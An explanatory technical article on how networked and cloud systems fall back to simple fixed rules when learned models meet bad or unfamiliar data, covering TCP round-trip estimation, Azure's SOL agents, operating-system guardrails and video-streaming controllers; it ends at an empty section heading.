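# Falling back to simple rules when learned models of a network meet unfamiliar data

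## How a learned model of a network works and how new data can mislead it

Computer, mobile and electricity networks have limited capacity and carry loads that vary from minute to minute. They need continual decisions about how to share that capacity, such as which route traffic takes or how fast a sender may send. For most of the history of networking, engineers wrote the rules for these decisions by hand. Such a rule is a heuristic, a simple decision procedure that does not change with new data, such as "halve the sending rate when a packet goes missing". A learned model is a predictor or controller that does the same job, but its behaviour comes from data. Engineers collect past measurements, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match what the network did.

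Operators use learned models because the relation between what they can measure and what the network will do next is often too complex to write down. Unlike a heuristic, a learned model gets its behavior from data, so wrong or unfamiliar data can make it behave badly.

### Measuring, predicting, acting and updating

A server stores a video as short segments, each in several qualities, and every few seconds the video player must choose which quality to request next. The right choice depends on throughput, meaning how much data the link can carry in the next few seconds. The video freezes if the quality is too high, because the download falls behind the playback, and the picture is needlessly blurry if the quality is too low.

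The player first measures throughput. Dash Industry Forum's *streaming_models_ThroughputModel.js*, part of the open-source player dash.js, divides the bits in each downloaded segment by the download time. Measurements like this, which a machine or network takes of itself, are called telemetry. The player then predicts future throughput. The simplest method uses the last reading as the forecast, but *Analyzing TCP Throughput Stability and Predictability with Implications for Adaptive Video Streaming* (2015) calls a single reading a very noisy estimator that can make the picture quality swing back and forth. An average over several readings is steadier. According to Dash Industry Forum's *Throughput Calculation*, dash.js by default uses an average that gives older readings less and less weight, and most of the player's quality rules take that average as an input. The player then requests a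 segment, and the download produces a new reading that updates the average for the next request.

Larger models run the same loop with more inputs. In *ML-Based Real-Time Downlink Performance Prediction in Standalone 5G NR Using Smartphones*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) built a small 5G cell from a desktop computer and two phones. They trained five kinds of regression model to predict download speed from four radio measurements, including channel quality and the share of data blocks that arrive damaged. They used 80% of the data for training and the other 20% for testing. This is the usual way to check a predictor, but a test set from the same measurement campaign only shows how well the model does in conditions like those of the campaign.

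The model can be updated in two ways. Engineers can gather new data, retrain the model away from the live system and install the result as a new version. Or, in online updating, the system can change the model while the service it supports keeps running, as the video player does after each segment. Online updating is hard to combine with inspection, which here means any check of a model version by people, tests or proof, before or after it goes live. A team that installs a new version once a month can examine it first. If the model changes with every reading, the team has no time to examine each state and can only check the update procedure and watch the results.

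### What one bad reading does

Suppose the player keeps one number, its estimate of throughput, and updates it like this:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × new reading

A weighted average updated with each new measurement is about the smallest possible learned model, and networks have used one for decades. TCP, the protocol that delivers much of the internet's data reliably, has to estimate how long a packet's round trip takes. Saylor Academy's *TCP's Retransmission Timeout* gives the original specification's formula, which averages the old estimate and the new measurement, with a weight of 0.8 or 0.9 on the old estimate. The later standard, IETF's *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, still uses a smoothed round-trip time.

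The link carries 50 Mbit/s (million bits per second), and the estimate is also 50. Ordinary browser caching can produce a reading of 5,000 Mbit/s. A four-second segment of video at 25 Mbit/s contains 100 megabits, which take two seconds to cross the link. If the browser already has the segment in its cache, the data may arrive in 20 milliseconds, and dividing bits by time gives that reading.

A reading far from the rest is an outlier. *What are outliers in the data?*, from the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, lets the analyst decide how far away a reading must be to count as one. It also advises finding out why an outlier appeared before removing it, since some outliers are bad data and others carry real information about the process.

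Here the outlier is plainly bad data, but the update formula gives it the same weight as any other reading. The estimate becomes 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 545, nearly eleven times the true value. Each normal reading of 50 then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the initial error of 495 falls to 495 × 0.9ⁿ after *n* normal readings. After 20 of them, the estimate is still about 110. It takes 44 to bring the estimate back within 10% of the true value, although the fault lasted for only one reading.

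The median does much better. The player sorts the last 11 readings and takes the middle one. With ten readings of 50 and one of 5,000, the middle one is 50, and it would still be 50 if the bad reading were a million. The ordinary mean of the same 11 readings is 500.

*Analyzing TCP Throughput Stability* describes a compromise, the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the readings and so shrinks the influence of very large ones. Here it comes to 54.9. The protection works in one direction only. Replace the 5,000 with a faulty reading of 0.5 and the harmonic mean drops to 5. (The dash.js documentation warns that extremely large values have a significant impact on the harmonic mean. The arithmetic points the other way.)

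dash.js also has a hand-written filter for the cache problem. Where the browser supplies detailed timing data, the player ignores any segment for which no bytes crossed the network. Where it does not, the player ignores any segment that arrived faster than a set threshold. The check on bytes settles the matter. The check on speed cannot tell a cached segment from a very fast link, and on such a link it would throw away correct readings.

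### Telling a fault from a change

Suppose the link really falls from 50 to 5 Mbit/s because the viewer has walked out of the house and the phone has moved to a weak mobile signal. The first reading of 5 looks as odd as a faulty one, so a filter that discards readings more than a factor of five above or below the estimate discards it. Because the estimate then never moves, the filter discards all the later readings too. An estimator that accepts each new reading at once would follow the drop, but it would also accept the faulty reading of 5,000.

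| Method | Estimate right after one faulty reading of 5,000 | Readings needed to come within 10% after a real fall to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last reading only | 5,000 | 1 |
| Running average, 0.9 and 0.1 | 545 | 43 |
| Running average with the discarding filter | 50 | never |
| Median of the last 11 | 50 | 6 |

The "never" case in that table occurred in TCP senders. A sender that receives no acknowledgement in time assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. If an acknowledgement then arrives, the sender cannot tell which copy it belongs to, so the measured delay may be wrong. Some implementations ignored these measurements. Karn and Partridge showed what happens when the true delay jumps in *Improving Round-Trip Time Estimates in Reliable Transport Protocols*.

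Suppose a sender estimates the round-trip time at 100 milliseconds and waits twice that long, 200 milliseconds, for an acknowledgement before resending a packet. The main path then fails, and traffic moves to a slower one with a round-trip time of 300 milliseconds. The sender now resends every packet before the first acknowledgement can arrive. Because an acknowledgement could be for either copy, every measurement is doubtful and the sender discards it. The estimate stays at 100 milliseconds while the network fills with duplicates.

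Because the filter kept the estimator from correcting itself, Karn and Partridge relied on a simple rule that TCP already had and that did not depend on the estimate. After each timeout, the sender lengthens its waiting time in a fixed way, such as by doubling it. Karn's algorithm still ignores the doubtful measurements, but it keeps the lengthened waiting time for the next packet. With a wait of 400 milliseconds, that packet's acknowledgement arrives before the sender transmits a second copy. This gives a clean measurement, and the estimate starts to move. With a weight of 0.875 on the old value, three clean measurements are enough in this example, and Karn and Partridge calculated that six suffice even for a very large jump. They reported that an implementation kept its estimates stable over amateur packet radio, where more than half of the packets were often lost.

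Without such a rule, the general remedy is to wait. A real change lasts longer than a passing fault, so several surprising readings in a row are evidence of a change. The median of 11 has this delay built in, since it doesn't move until the sixth reading of 5. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that waits explicitly. When a prediction misses by much more than usual, the procedure checks the next reading. If the error has returned to normal, it treats the odd reading as a passing disturbance. If the error persists, it sends the reading to a second detector that accumulates evidence of lasting change. Wang and colleagues accept that some delay is unavoidable, because nobody can classify the newest reading without at least one more.

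They also describe how outliers can interfere with detecting real changes. A run of outliers can look like a change and trigger an unnecessary reset, which discards what the model had correctly learned. Extreme outliers can also distort the model so badly that a real change goes unnoticed. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) describes a related difficulty as central to the field, which is that building a good anomaly detector should start with data that contains no anomalies.

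Waiting for more readings before accepting a change makes a detector less likely to mistake outliers for a change, but more likely to miss a real change that is brief. In *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) calculate the minimum wait for their method, which splits readings into segments. One of their examples is a probe that engineers lower into a bore-hole to detect changes of rock, and that occasionally malfunctions and records very low values. The method adds a penalty β for each new segment and caps the penalty for any single ill-fitting reading at K. Treating *n* odd readings as outliers therefore adds at most *n* × K, and they prove that every segment the method reports must be longer than β/K. If β is five times K, a change needs at least six readings. The method will probably mistake a real layer of rock thinner than that for a malfunction,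 and it will mistake a malfunction for a layer of rock if the probe sticks at one wrong value for longer than that.

Six readings can take a long time because the video player gets only one per segment. At 5 Mbit/s, a 100-megabit segment takes 20 seconds to arrive. If the player kept requesting that quality until the median moved, it would spend two minutes downloading 24 seconds of video.

Sometimes evidence from outside the readings can shorten the wait, as when the browser reports that no bytes crossed the network. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies on monitoring learned models, argue that such context often determines the right response. In their example, a website's logs show a sudden drop in visits from younger users, and the same statistical alert could have different causes. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers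 has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed what younger users do, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed the format of the logs, the data pipeline needs repair.

### Bad data, a changed world, a worse version

The running average has so far been the example of a learned model, and it shows two of the ways such models go wrong in use. Larger models, which engineers retrain and replace, can go wrong in another way.

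**Bad data enters the model.** The network has not changed, but a reading of it is wrong, and updating the model with that reading introduces an error that remains after the measurement fault ends. The right response is to reject the reading or, if it has already corrupted the model, to restore an earlier state of the model.

**The data differ from the training data.** Here the readings are correct, but the model's predictions from them are wrong. A lasting change in the data, compared with the training data, is a distribution shift. A single input unlike those in the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD. The two can occur together, but a shift can also occur without OOD inputs. For example, a mobile operator might change how it divides capacity among users, so that the same signal strength brings a lower speed from then on. The inputs still resemble the training data, so an OOD detector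 won't flag them, even though the predictions are wrong. Leest and colleagues count this kind of shift, in which the relation between input and outcome changes, among the hardest to detect.

Conditions also differ from place to place. For *A Multi-Agent System for 5G Throughput Prediction in Multi-Operator Urban Environments*, Kabeer, Nordin and colleagues (2026) collected 48,618 one-second samples from three operators in a Malaysian city, on foot, on a shuttle bus and on an elevated busway. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. For downloads, one model for all conditions reached 0.326, while the best model trained for a single operator and kind of traffic reached 0.931. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of specialising because it uses only the best specialised model, and for YouTube traffic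 the gap was small (0.291 against 0.339). From earlier work, they conclude that a model tuned to one operator or way of travelling becomes substantially less accurate when used for another.

It is also hard to tell in advance which data will be unfamiliar to a learned model. *NSMA* (2026), a study of learned controllers for video quality, found that the usual criteria of a dataset's origin, average bandwidth and variance were misleading. The controllers did well on the dataset that looked hard by those criteria and failed on the one that looked safe, because of finer patterns in the bandwidth.

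**A new version can be worse than the old one.** Retraining is the usual remedy for a model that has gone out of date, but the new data may contain faults or cover an untypical week, or the training run may have a bug. The faulty version then replaces one that people had inspected and used, and this can happen even when the network is normal. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) notes that deploying a new model generally carries a higher risk, and weighs the cost of each retraining against the errors the older model would go on making. By that measure, methods that retrain whenever they detect a shift do poorly when retraining is expensive, because they recommend it far too often.

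One response to these problems is to keep a fallback, which is a simpler rule, controller or older version of the model that takes over when the operator no longer trusts the learned model. The measured condition that switches control to it is called the trigger. An older version can serve as the fallback if the data has not changed since that version last worked. A fixed heuristic suits more situations because it has no training data that new data could differ from. It also does not learn, so a bad reading can spoil one decision without changing the rule for the next. Since the rule stays the same, an inspection done once remains valid, and the rule is often short enough for an engineer to check every case.

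The heuristic can still make bad decisions. It reads the same telemetry as the learned model, so a faulty sensor can mislead both. Its author also designed it with certain conditions in mind, even if no dataset records them. *NetRL* (2026) compares a learned controller for video streaming with other methods, including BOLA, a hand-written rule that picks the video quality from the amount of video already downloaded. BOLA scored 0.72 for quality of experience on the standard test, but only 0.42 and 0.56 on two sets of synthetic network recordings that were more demanding than the learned controller's training data. Every method scored lower on these recordings, but the learned controller still beat BOLA, with 0.53 and 0.68. These results come from simulations run by the learned controller's developers, who had an interest in showing that it worked well. Taken at face value, they mean that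 an operator who switched to BOLA because the conditions were unfamiliar would have given viewers a worse experience.

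## Cloud servers: models that learn from local readings

Developers can test a finished learned video controller before any viewer depends on it. This may be impossible on a cloud server, where some models learn from the server's own readings while already helping to run it.

A cloud provider such as Microsoft's Azure rents out virtual machines, which are software computers that share one physical server. Each server also runs small management programs, or agents, which watch for faults, collect telemetry and divide up processor time, memory and power. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, counted 77 of these agents in Azure. The agents made their decisions with fixed heuristics or with the results of earlier analysis. The researchers, from Stanford, Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, judged that 35% of them could benefit from learning on the server. SOL, short for Safe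 On-Node Learning, is their framework for building such agents, and they tried it on three:

- SmartOverclock runs the processor above its normal speed when a customer's work gains from it. It learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Every second it looks at how many instructions per second the processor completes and picks a speed, and one time in ten it picks at random to keep testing the alternatives.
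- SmartHarvest lends a customer's idle processor cores to low-priority jobs. It predicts the largest number of cores the customer will need in the next 25 milliseconds and lends out the rest.
- SmartMemory decides which parts of a customer's data stay in fast, expensive memory and which can move to slower, cheaper memory.

These models have to learn on the server itself. SmartHarvest reads processor use every 50 microseconds and predicts 25 milliseconds ahead, so a prediction from a central service could arrive after the moment it describes. Scanning the memory of one 16-gigabyte virtual machine every 300 milliseconds produces 100 megabytes of telemetry a minute, and sending that much data off the server would probably slow customers' work.

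The models learn the behavior of a customer's program, which the provider cannot look inside and whose properties it does not know in advance. Engineers therefore have no finished model to inspect, and two servers with identical agents will end up with different models. As with any online updating, engineers can inspect only the parts that stay fixed, which here are the learning procedure, the checks around it and the fallback. Wang, Berger and colleagues accept that bad models will sometimes run in production and concentrate on protecting customers from those models' decisions.

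### The safeguards in order

SOL splits every agent into a model, which collects readings, learns and predicts, and an actuator, which changes the clock speed or moves the cores. An agent's developer has to write checks for both parts. SmartOverclock is an example of how these checks work together.

The agent checks each reading before the model learns from it. A count of instructions per second must lie between zero and an upper limit, which is the processor's top clock speed multiplied by the most instructions it can complete in one cycle. The agent discards any reading outside that range. If too few valid readings arrive in the time allowed, SOL skips the learning step for that round.

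Valid readings can still produce a bad model, such as when a workload changes at random and offers no pattern to learn. SOL therefore assesses the model at regular intervals. SmartOverclock's learning procedure tries to raise a score called the reward. To assess the model, SmartOverclock subtracts the reward it would expect at normal speed from the reward it observed when overclocking. If the average difference over the last ten rounds falls below a threshold, the model fails the assessment.

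SOL then intercepts the model's predictions and passes the actuator a default prediction instead. The developer chooses this fallback to harm customers as little as possible, even if the server then runs less efficiently. For SmartOverclock, the default is normal speed.

SOL withholds a distrusted model's output, but the model keeps collecting readings, updating itself and making predictions. Engineers call this shadow mode, in which a model works on live data but its output has no effect. Continuing to learn gives the model a chance to recover after the workload changes, whereas a model that stopped learning would stay just as wrong.

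The fallback can cut off data that the model needs, because no reading shows what a higher speed would do while the processor stays at normal speed. To supply the missing readings, SmartOverclock keeps trying other speeds at random for a small part of the customer's time, even while the fallback is active.

Every prediction also has an expiry time. Agents run at low priority and within tight resource limits (Wang, Berger and colleagues give the example of 1% of the processor and 200 megabytes of memory), so a busy server may delay them. A prediction that was right when the model made it can then arrive after the workload has changed. Default predictions expire too, since some depend on recent telemetry.

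SOL runs the actuator in a separate loop from the learning, so that it can still act when the last prediction has expired and the model is late or has stopped. If no usable prediction arrives within five seconds, SmartOverclock's actuator returns the processor to normal speed. SmartHarvest's actuator waits 100 milliseconds.

The actuator also runs a check that ignores the model and measures the final effect on the server. SmartOverclock calculates the share of processor cycles that do useful work rather than being halted or stalled. If that share has stayed low over the past 100 seconds, the agent returns to normal speed until activity picks up, because a faster clock would mostly waste power. Wang, Berger and colleagues describe this kind of check as a last line of defense, because it often reacts only after some harm has occurred.

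Finally, every agent needs a clean-up function that stops it and restores the server's ordinary settings. The function has to work whether the agent is running normally, has crashed or is hanging. An operator can use it without knowing how the agent works.

The safeguards added little code. The original SmartHarvest had 1,900 lines, and the SOL version with the full set of safeguards has 1,990. Deciding what to measure and where to set each threshold is harder, and the SOL developers set most of their thresholds by experiment.

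### Experiments with injected faults

Wang, Berger and colleagues tested the agents on a single server with two 26-core processors. They ran benchmark programs in place of customers' work and inserted the faults themselves. The results therefore measure how well each safeguard handles the fault it was designed for, but not how often such faults occur in production on Azure or how often a safeguard would step in needlessly.

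To test the effect of bad readings, the researchers ran SmartOverclock on a workload that receives a batch of heavy computation every 100 seconds and is idle in between. They replaced some of the agent's readings with values outside the possible range. When 5% of the readings were invalid, performance fell by 17% without validation, but with validation it stayed at the level of an agent that had received only good data. The running average was also sensitive to bad data, since a single bad reading threw it off for dozens of steps. When too many readings were invalid for the model to predict at all, the limit on waiting returned the cores to normal speed.

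They then broke the model so that it always chose the highest speed. The broken model raised power draw 268% above the proper level on a program that spends its time waiting for the disk and gains nothing from a faster processor. With the model check in place, the increase was 18%. They also ran the broken model on a data store that always benefits from overclocking, where it did well. Those results would not have revealed the fault, and the model would have started wasting power as soon as the workload changed.

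To test the effect of late predictions, the researchers timed a 30-second delay in the learning loop to start just as a batch of work finished and the processor no longer needed its high speed. An agent that waited for the next prediction used 36% more power, while the SOL agent, which stopped waiting after five seconds, used 3% more.

SmartMemory had to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. The researchers tested it on a hard-to-learn workload that repeatedly ran for 150 seconds and then slept for 80. SmartMemory met its target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them.

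They also ran the agent with only the final check, which looks at where memory accesses actually went. The agent recovered immediately from isolated violations. From about 800 seconds, however, the model was wrong for several rounds in a row, and the final check needed several minutes to repair the damage. The model check prevented that episode by withholding the predictions. To get reliable measurements for this check, SmartMemory scans a random tenth of the memory regions at the highest rate and works out how many accesses the model's slower schedule would have missed. If it would have missed more than 25%, the agent switches to a cautious default that keeps the most-used 95% of regions in fast memory. The model, by comparison, aims to keep the regions that account for 80% of accesses there.

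Even with every safeguard, the agent missed its target a tenth of the time. Its emergency measure is to move the 100 busiest regions back into fast memory, but it can move only as many as fit. A badly chosen simple rule, which always scanned at the slowest rate, did much worse, meeting the target as little as 9% of the time on more ordinary workloads.

### Readings that are in range and still wrong

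The injected readings in the overclocking test were impossible values, which are the easiest kind to catch. The SmartHarvest agent has a subtler problem with short bursts of demand. Wang, Arya and colleagues (2021) gave each test customer ten cores in *SmartHarvest*, the paper that introduced the agent. The customers used only about two cores on average but needed between five and eight during bursts.

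Suppose the agent has left a customer four cores and lent out the other six, and the customer now needs six. The counter shows four busy cores. This reading is accurate and well within range, but it understates demand because the customer could not use more cores than it had. A model trained on this reading predicts that four cores are enough. The agent then leaves four again in the next round, so the next reading cannot exceed four either and appears to confirm the mistaken prediction.

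SOL's version of the agent therefore discards all readings from periods in which the customer used every available core. When Wang, Berger and colleagues switched this rule off, the model consistently underestimated how many cores the customer would need. The 99th-percentile latency (the time within which 99% of requests finish) rose by as much as 40% for two programs, one for recognizing images and one for translation. With the rule on, the increase stayed well under the 10% that the designers considered acceptable.

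Discarding readings would not be enough. If a customer has four cores but needs three half the time and six the other half, only the readings of three survive. The model would learn that three cores are enough, which is worse than if no readings were discarded. The original SmartHarvest addresses this by giving cores back. As soon as it finds every core busy, it sets the customer's share to one more than the peak of the past second. In the example, the share rises from four to five, then six, then seven. With seven cores, the customer uses six and leaves one idle, so the reading shows real demand again. The learning procedure also penalizes predictions that are too low more than those that are too high.

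If customers' virtual processors still have to wait too long for a physical core, SmartHarvest stops lending cores for ten seconds. The model keeps learning during this time, and its data is better than usual because the customers have all their cores. Without the random trials, SmartOverclock's fallback would instead cut off its model's data.

Other cloud systems run into the same bias. *Lorentz* (2024), which recommends how much capacity a customer should rent, calls it workload censoring. Any demand above the rented capacity is recorded as equal to it, so the system overestimates the spare capacity. It uses a separate calculation to size such workloads. *Autothrottle* (2022) describes a controller that sets processor limits for the small services that make up a larger application. When a service often hits its limit, the controller has to raise the limit step by step to find the real demand.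 The controller can cut the limit in a single step when the service rarely hits it, because past use is then a good guide.

Full load is one source of readings that are valid but misleading. Range checks can miss such readings because their limits must be wide enough for every legitimate workload. If a processor runs at up to 2.3 billion cycles a second and can complete four instructions per cycle, the check must accept any reading up to 9.2 billion instructions a second. For a program that completes 1.5 billion, a reading six times the true value would still pass.

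Such errors can be accidental. Wang, Berger and colleagues mention misconfigured drivers and measurements whose meaning changes between processors or operating systems. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, warn that a hostile program could also deliberately steer a learned model into decisions that harm other programs on the machine. The program would not need to forge any readings, because the model measures the program's own behavior. It could also change that behavior so gradually that no reading looks odd beside the one before. For example, readings that grow by 1% a second double in about 70 seconds.

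Robust estimation can limit the damage in some of these cases. If 20% of the readings are bad, however extreme they are, the median of all the readings still lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the good ones. This protection requires a majority of good readings. If a counter always reads 30% too high, the median is also 30% too high. If the readings drift slowly, a median over recent readings drifts with them. Comparing new readings with a fixed older sample would reveal the drift but also raise an alarm whenever a customer's workload really changed.

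Robust methods also suit SmartHarvest poorly because they protect the estimate of typical demand, while the agent has to predict the peak. If a customer needs three cores in six periods and six cores in four, with four cores available throughout, the median reading is three, which is correct, but the highest is four when it should be six. Filtering out unusually high readings would make the peak estimate worse, because a rare burst that the agent measured in full would look like an outlier. Statistics can't recover demand that nobody measured, so the agent needs a different kind of measurement, such as SmartMemory's sample at the highest rate or SmartHarvest's readings with spare cores.

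### When the fallback depends on the same sensors

If a faulty sensor misleads both the learned model and its fallback, engineers call it a common cause of failure. Some of SOL's three agents are more exposed to this problem than others.

| Agent | The model learns from | The fallback | The final check measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | Instructions completed per second | Normal clock speed | Share of processor cycles doing useful work |
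| SmartHarvest | Number of busy cores | Return the borrowed cores | Time that virtual processors wait for a physical core |
| SmartMemory | Scans of which memory pages were in use | Keep the most-used 95% of regions in fast memory | Hardware counts of accesses to fast and slow memory |

Running at normal speed and returning the cores require no readings, so a faulty sensor cannot distort either action. SmartMemory's fallback is more vulnerable to faulty readings because it ranks the regions using the same scans as the model.

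The decision to switch, however, always depends on a measurement. SOL's final checks use a different measurement from the one the model learns from, so one faulty counter should not disable both the model and the check. But the separation is only partial, because SmartHarvest's two measurements both come from the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and SmartOverclock's both come from the processor's own counters. A bad update to either source could corrupt the model and its check together. The expiry times all rely on the system clock.

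SmartOverclock's model check is even less independent, because it calculates the reward from the same instruction counts that the model learns from. If the counter exaggerated the benefit of high speeds, the model would overclock too much and still pass the check. The final check might detect this on an idle machine. None of the published experiments corrupted a model's sensor and its check's sensor at the same time, so the objection still applies to such faults.

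Another approach is to limit the model permanently, so that nobody has to notice when it is wrong. Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, built a guard that does this for servers that answer requests to AI models. A learned component predicts how long requests will take and proposes which ones to accept. Whatever the component proposes, the guard reserves a fixed number of places in each time window for customers with a guaranteed service and runs their requests first. The guard does not predict response times, so a wrong prediction cannot affect its decisions.

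Tsai tested the guard on one machine with two graphics processors. He scaled the learned component's predictions by four factors and ran each setting ten times. None of the 2,880 guaranteed requests missed its deadline with the guard, but between 86% and 94% missed theirs without it. Customers without a guarantee got worse service as a result. In one run with the predictions at their worst, about 98% of their requests were late.

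The guard depends on a suitable reserve and correct customer labels. When Tsai reserved about 19% more places than the machine could serve, 69% of the guaranteed requests missed their deadlines. With a recorded pattern of real, bursty traffic, about a third of the guaranteed customers' requests went unmet because they exceeded the fixed reserve, compared with about 90% when the server accepted everything. The guard also needs a label showing which customer sent each request. In a separate test on other request-routing software, Tsai introduced a fault in the labels, and all five test requests missed their deadlines. Tsai's guard takes the label from an earlier, authenticated step, but it could not detect a label that was wrong from the start. It therefore depends on a label instead of a sensor, though engineers can at least secure the label before any learned component runs.

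### Guardrails for operating systems

SOL ties each check to one agent. Saxena and colleagues object that this leaves out goals that several learned models affect together, such as sharing processor time fairly, and that developers still have to write a lot of checking code by hand. They propose guardrails for the operating system, the software that manages a computer's processor, memory and storage. Each guardrail pairs a property that should hold with an action to take when it does not. Developers would write both in a short standard form, and a tool would turn them into monitors that run inside the operating system.

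A property can concern the model's inputs, its outputs or the behavior of the whole system. For example, it could require that inputs resemble the training data, or that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. The proposed test for a model that decides what to keep in a cache is whether it does better than choosing at random. Some properties can also detect bad hand-written rules. Saxena and colleagues point out that under today's rules, page faults, the delays when a program needs data that is not ready in memory, can take hundreds of milliseconds.

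The possible actions are to report the problem, replace the model with a known safe policy, retrain it, or free resources by lowering the priority of other tasks or, in the extreme, ending them. Replacement works quickly because most operating-system heuristics need little history and can often start making decisions at once. Retraining takes longer, and Saxena and colleagues expect it to happen offline. Engineers could then inspect the new version before installing it, which SOL doesn't allow. Saxena and colleagues also warn that a malicious program might provoke violations to force constant retraining.

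The worked example uses LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a request to a flash drive will be fast or slow, so that the system can send slow requests to another copy of the data. The harmful mistake is predicting "fast" for a request that turns out to be slow. The guardrail checks for this mistake once a second, and if it affects more than 5% of requests, the guardrail turns the model off and returns to the default policy. In the plotted run, the average delay fell after the switch and stayed below that of LinnOS without a guardrail.

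This is a demonstration in a short workshop paper, and it leaves open how the model would return to service. The example rule turns the model off but has no condition for turning it back on. The measure the rule relies on is also unavailable once the model stops predicting, unless the model keeps running in shadow mode, as SOL's models do. Using several guardrails at once raises another problem, which Saxena and colleagues list as unsolved. One guardrail might turn off a model for using too much processor time. The default policy might then break a limit on delays, causing a second guardrail to turn the model back on, and the system could alternate between the two violations indefinitely.

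The same team has since made guardrails part of a larger plan for an operating system built around learned models. *LDOS*, an article on the website of SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, describes a system that would train its models offline, install them without a restart, monitor their decisions and retrain them automatically when they fall short. If that cycle runs without people, only automatic tests can check each new version. The team has also used formal verifiers (programs that check mathematically whether a property holds) to guide the training of models for network congestion and for small cloud services. Saxena and colleagues had already pointed out that a proof needs a mathematical model of the system, which is hard to write for an operating system and only approximates the real one. The monitors would therefore have to keep running anyway, and *LDOS*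 still lists them among the research directions.

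## Video streaming: handing control to a simple rule in unfamiliar conditions

Saxena and colleagues want guardrails to check, among other things, that a model's inputs resemble its training data. To do this, a system needs a measurement it can take while running and a response for when the measurement looks bad. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) developed both for a learned network controller in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their "online safety assurance problem" is to decide whether the controller's next decision is reliable, given the training data and everything the controller has observed since deployment. If the decision is not reliable, an established simple rule takes over.

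Rotman and colleagues used video streaming as their test case in *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems* (2020), a networking workshop paper whose findings they describe as preliminary. They expected the problem to persist even for models trained on data from a live service, because a finite set of recordings cannot cover every condition a network will produce.

### The learned controller and the simple rule

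A video player keeps a buffer, which is video it has downloaded but not yet shown. Playback uses up one second of buffer every second, and each finished download adds a segment. The picture freezes when a download takes longer than the buffer lasts. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSABR*, write this as

stall = max(download time − seconds in the buffer, 0)

where the download time is the size of the segment divided by the throughput. Suppose the buffer holds 10 seconds and the player requests a four-second segment at 4.3 Mbit/s just as the link falls to 1 Mbit/s. The segment contains 17.2 megabits and takes 17.2 seconds to arrive, so the viewer looks at a frozen picture for 7.2 seconds. At 0.3 Mbit/s the segment would have arrived in 1.2 seconds.

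Rotman and colleagues score a viewing session with a formula that is standard in this field:

quality of experience = sum of bitrates − μ × total stalling time − sum of changes in bitrate from one segment to the next

μ sets how heavily stalls count. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) uses 4.3 for the same learned controller, with bitrates in Mbit/s and stalls in seconds. At that value, the 7.2-second stall subtracts 31 points, while the segment that caused it adds 4.3. Three segments at 4, 4 and 1 Mbit/s with two seconds of stalling score 9 − 8.6 − 3 = −2.6, while three at a steady 2 Mbit/s score 6. A controller that occasionally picks too high a bitrate can score far below one that stays at a modest bitrate.

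The learned controller is Pensieve, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of network throughput. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) lists its 25 inputs: the last bitrate, the throughput and download time of each of the past eight segments, the buffer level, the number of segments left, and the six available bitrates. Pensieve outputs a probability for each of these six bitrates. During training, a second network learns to estimate the value of the current state, which is the total score the controller can expect from then on.

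The fallback rule, Buffer-Based, chooses video quality according to the buffer level. Such a rule might request the lowest quality when the buffer holds less than 5 seconds, the highest when it holds more than 15, and something in between otherwise. It doesn't forecast throughput, so the false reading of 5,000 Mbit/s from a cached segment, which ruined the running average earlier, has no effect on it. But it reacts more slowly, because a weak link doesn't affect its choice until the buffer has begun to drain.

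### Three ways to notice unfamiliar conditions

The first of the three triggers is based on the controller's input. After each segment, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the ten latest throughput readings, then combines the five latest pairs into a sample of ten numbers. A one-class support vector machine classifies the sample. It learns only from normal examples, drawing a boundary around a small region that contains most of them, and returns +1 for a new sample inside the boundary and −1 for one outside. The five pairs cover 14 segments, or about a minute of video. For artificial data with very erratic throughput, Rotman and colleagues needed 30 pairs, which cover 39 segments, or more than two and a half minutes.

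Another trigger compares the decisions of several controllers. Rotman and colleagues trained five copies of Pensieve on the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. In a familiar state, the copies should assign similar probabilities to the six bitrates. The trigger drops the two copies furthest from the average and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the other three lie from their mean. For a copy with probabilities *p* and a mean with probabilities *q*, the divergence is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all the bitrates, which is zero when *p* and *q* are equal.

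With only two bitrates to choose from, three copies might give the higher one probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6, and the three divergences from it add up to 0.87. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the total would be only 0.02.

The remaining trigger uses five value networks, all trained to estimate the future score of the same controller. It again drops the two most distant outputs and adds up the distances of the other three from their average. Estimates of 40, 41 and 42 give a disagreement of 2, while 40, 10 and −25 give 67.

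Both disagreement triggers raise an alarm when the variance of this number over the last five steps exceeds a threshold. If three networks disagreed strongly but by the same amount at every step, the variance would be zero and neither trigger would fire.

The novelty trigger took less than eight seconds to train, compared with about eight hours for each extra copy of Pensieve and four for each value network. During streaming, the three triggers take between 0.5 and 4 milliseconds per decision, a negligible delay when decisions are seconds apart.

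### Several alarms in a row

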